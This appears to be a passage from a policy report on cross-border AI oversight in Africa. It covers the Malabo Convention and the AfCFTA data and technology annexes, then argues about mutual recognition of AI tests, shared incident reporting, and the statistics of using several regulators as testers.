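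The differences between national rules may be easier to fix than they look. In *Cross-Border Data Flows and Digital Trade Integration in Africa*, Abdulquadir (2026) compared the rules of Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa with those of the planned African digital market, and concluded that most of the differences reflect regulators' capacity and the order in which they have acted, more than deep legal conflict. This is a lawyer's reading of three relatively well-resourced countries, and it may not hold for Rwanda or Zambia, whose laws require data to be stored domestically. But it suggests that more staff to issue decisions could allow some data to cross borders without new legislation.

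### The African agreements

African governments have several ways of joining up their rules, most of them unfinished.

| Means | Possible use in AI oversight | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malabo Convention | Common duties on data protection and cybersecurity | In force since June 2023, with 16 to 20 of 55 countries |
| African Union Data Policy Framework | Shared advice for national data laws | Endorsed in 2022; not binding |
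| Continental health data framework | Shared advice on health records | Validated in October 2026; not final |
| Free-trade area's data transfer annex | Freer movement of business data, and access for investigators | Adopted in February 2025; not in force |
| Mutual recognition of AI tests | One country accepts another's results | Not provided for in the free-trade area's data and technology annexes |
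| Shared AI incident reports | Warnings about faults in use | No specific duty in those annexes |

The African Union adopted the Malabo Convention in 2014 to cover electronic transactions, personal data and cybersecurity in one treaty. Chatham House argues in *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) that this combination slowed ratification, because most countries had dealt with these subjects in separate laws. A list from the African Union (2024) shows 16 ratifications, and Chatham House gave the same number in October 2025. Youth Democracy Cohort's *The Malabo Convention* puts the number at 20 as of 2026 but does not name the countries. In the African Union's list, Nigeria and South Africa had signed but not ratified, and Kenya had done neither. Kenya's Cabinet approved the treaty in 2025, but the National Assembly still had not, according to Naliaka's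 *Stakeholders urge ratification of Malabo Convention for effective digital governance in Kenya* (2026).

Ratification does not guarantee that data will move more freely. Rwanda ratified in 2019 and Zambia in 2020, and both passed their home-storage laws within two years of ratifying. The Youth Democracy Cohort notes that the convention also has no mechanism to monitor whether countries carry it out. Naliaka reports that Kenyan experts suggest letting the data commissioner keep a share of fines and registration fees. This would help pay for enforcement, but it would also give the commissioner a financial reason to impose fines.

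The Data Policy Framework needs no ratification because it only offers principles and recommendations. The newer health data framework is meant to guide national laws and make it safer to share data for disease surveillance. allAfrica's *AU Member States Validate African Continental Health Data Governance Framework* (2026) reports that the health data framework still has to be finalised and go through the African Union's policy process.

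The strongest text is the data transfer annex to the Digital Trade Protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA). In the version that AfCFTA (2025) compiled, Article 16 bars a member from restricting data transfers to another member when a business from a member country needs them for digital trade. That would make it harder for Rwanda and Zambia to keep their storage rules. Members can make exceptions for public health, security and other policy aims, if they restrict transfers no more than necessary. They can also restrict transfers of sensitive data, including health records, biometrics and data on ethnic origin, but must allow a transfer if the person the data describes consents.

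The annex would do less for people who test AI than for people who sell it. It does not cover data held by a government, such as public hospitals' records. It applies only to digital trade, so it probably excludes a university that shares recordings for a non-commercial test. It also gives foreign developers limited help, because the definition in the African Union's *AfCFTA Protocol on Digital Trade* requires a business to belong to a member country and have substantial operations in one. An American company's Kenyan subsidiary might qualify, but it could not pass sensitive data to its parent unless the person the data describes or the regulator agreed.

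Article 14 would let regulators require a company from another member country to hand over personal data for a specific investigation, so Tanzania could ask the Kenyan phone service for its records. A separate annex would let them demand source code to protect health or prevent discrimination, among other reasons. The annex defines source code as instructions that a programmer writes, usually in a form people can read. A model's parameters are numbers that no programmer wrote, so a company could argue that it need not hand over the model. A regulator would also lose access if it could not show that it can keep the code safe, which may be hard for a small office.

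All this is some way off. The protocol takes effect 30 days after the 22nd country deposits its ratification, and members then have five years to align their laws. As of 5 December 2026, Chitongo had found no date of entry into force and no published list of ratifications (*AfCFTA Digital Trade Protocol*, 2026). In September, the free-trade area still had no ratifications of its main newer protocols and hoped that Ghana and Kenya would help to start the process, according to Africa Intelligence (*AfCFTA steps up efforts to secure support for its second phase*, 2026). Even if the 22nd ratification had been deposited on 5 December, members would have until January 2032 to align their laws.

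### Accepting each other's tests and sharing failures

Under mutual recognition, Kenya would accept a test that Ghana had already run instead of repeating it. Under the data transfer annex, members should encourage recognition of each other's "regulatory outcomes", but this is about data protection. Under a related annex on emerging technologies, which covers AI, members are to harmonise their technical standards, but they do not have to accept each other's test results.

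If countries accept each other's test results, a developer could take its model to the most lenient tester and use that result everywhere. Kenya could reduce this risk by accepting only tests that come with their counts, scoring rules and a sample of the questions. It would also have to accept each test only as evidence of what it measured. Kenyan clinics might learn a good deal about a chatbot's medical knowledge from a Ghanaian test in English, but they could not learn from a test in Twi how it handles Dholuo.

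Shared incident reports would deal with faults that appear after a product goes on sale. If a clinic in Kisumu found that a chatbot had recommended ten times the right dose, a clinic in Kampala could check the same drug that day. The report would need the model's version, the language, the task and the mistake, but no information about the patient. The annexes require companies to report serious breaches of personal data, and require regulators to set up quick channels for exchanging information on data protection and online safety. A wrong dose is not a data breach, so governments would have to extend those channels to cover AI failures.

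They could build on existing groups. The Point's *Info Commission attains full NADPA-RAPDP membership* (2026) reports that Gambia joined a network of African data protection authorities in 2026. Tech & Biz News NG describes a separate group of legal and regulatory experts working on how to put the trade annexes into practice.

Between June and August 2025, police from 18 African countries and the United Kingdom made 1,209 arrests and recovered $97.4 million in Operation Serengeti 2.0, a crackdown on cybercrime that Interpol coordinated. Only 16 countries had ratified the Malabo Convention at the time, so at least two of the African countries taking part had not. Regulators could probably also begin exchanging failure counts and incident reports before the treaties are complete, although they would still need legal powers to make companies hand over evidence.

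### Whether several overseers catch more

Defenders of separate national oversight can reply that a single foreign tester would miss some faults. Several testers are more likely to catch a given fault if they are independent. If five such testers each have an even chance of catching it, all five will miss it about 3% of the time, while a single tester will miss it half the time.

Testers who use the same translated questions and the same automated judge are not independent. Let *s* be the share of faults that their common test cannot reveal, *p* each tester's chance of catching any other fault, and *k* the number of testers. Then

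$$P(\text{all miss})=s+(1-s)(1-p)^k$$

If *s* is 30% and *p* is 50%, five testers miss 32% of faults. Adding five more would reduce this only to just over 30%, and a single tester who asks different questions could reduce it further than those five would.

The joint tests include things that a single English-speaking institute might have missed, such as Kenya's mobile-payment fraud, the failures that appeared only in Korean, and the flaw that the French institute noticed in the judges' instructions. But the institutes shared tasks, tools and results, so their success is not evidence that five regulators would do as well without sharing their work.

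Several overseers may also be harder to pressure than one. A company can cut off a single critical evaluator more easily than five governments that negotiate access together. SAIIA's *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, an opinion article from a South African research institute, argues that the BRICS countries (a bloc that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) are more likely to bargain collectively than to agree on common rules, because they regulate differently by design. African health ministries could likewise demand access to a model as a group, while each keeps the right to publish its own findings.

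More overseers also mean more false alarms. If five regulators each independently reject a safe model 5% of the time, and any one of them can block it in all five countries, they will block a safe model about 23% of the time. Countries can avoid this by sharing their results without giving each other a veto.

Countries can also combine shared questions with local ones. Suppose five countries each use 150 of their 200 questions for a shared test and write the other 50 themselves. The 750 pooled questions would have about a 0.05% chance of missing a fault that affects 1% of answers, which is nearly as good as pooling all 1,000. Each country's 50 local questions would have about an 8% chance of missing a fault that affects 5% of local cases, but a 61% chance of missing one that affects 1%. Local experts should therefore use them to test for risks they already suspect, such as mobile-money fraud.
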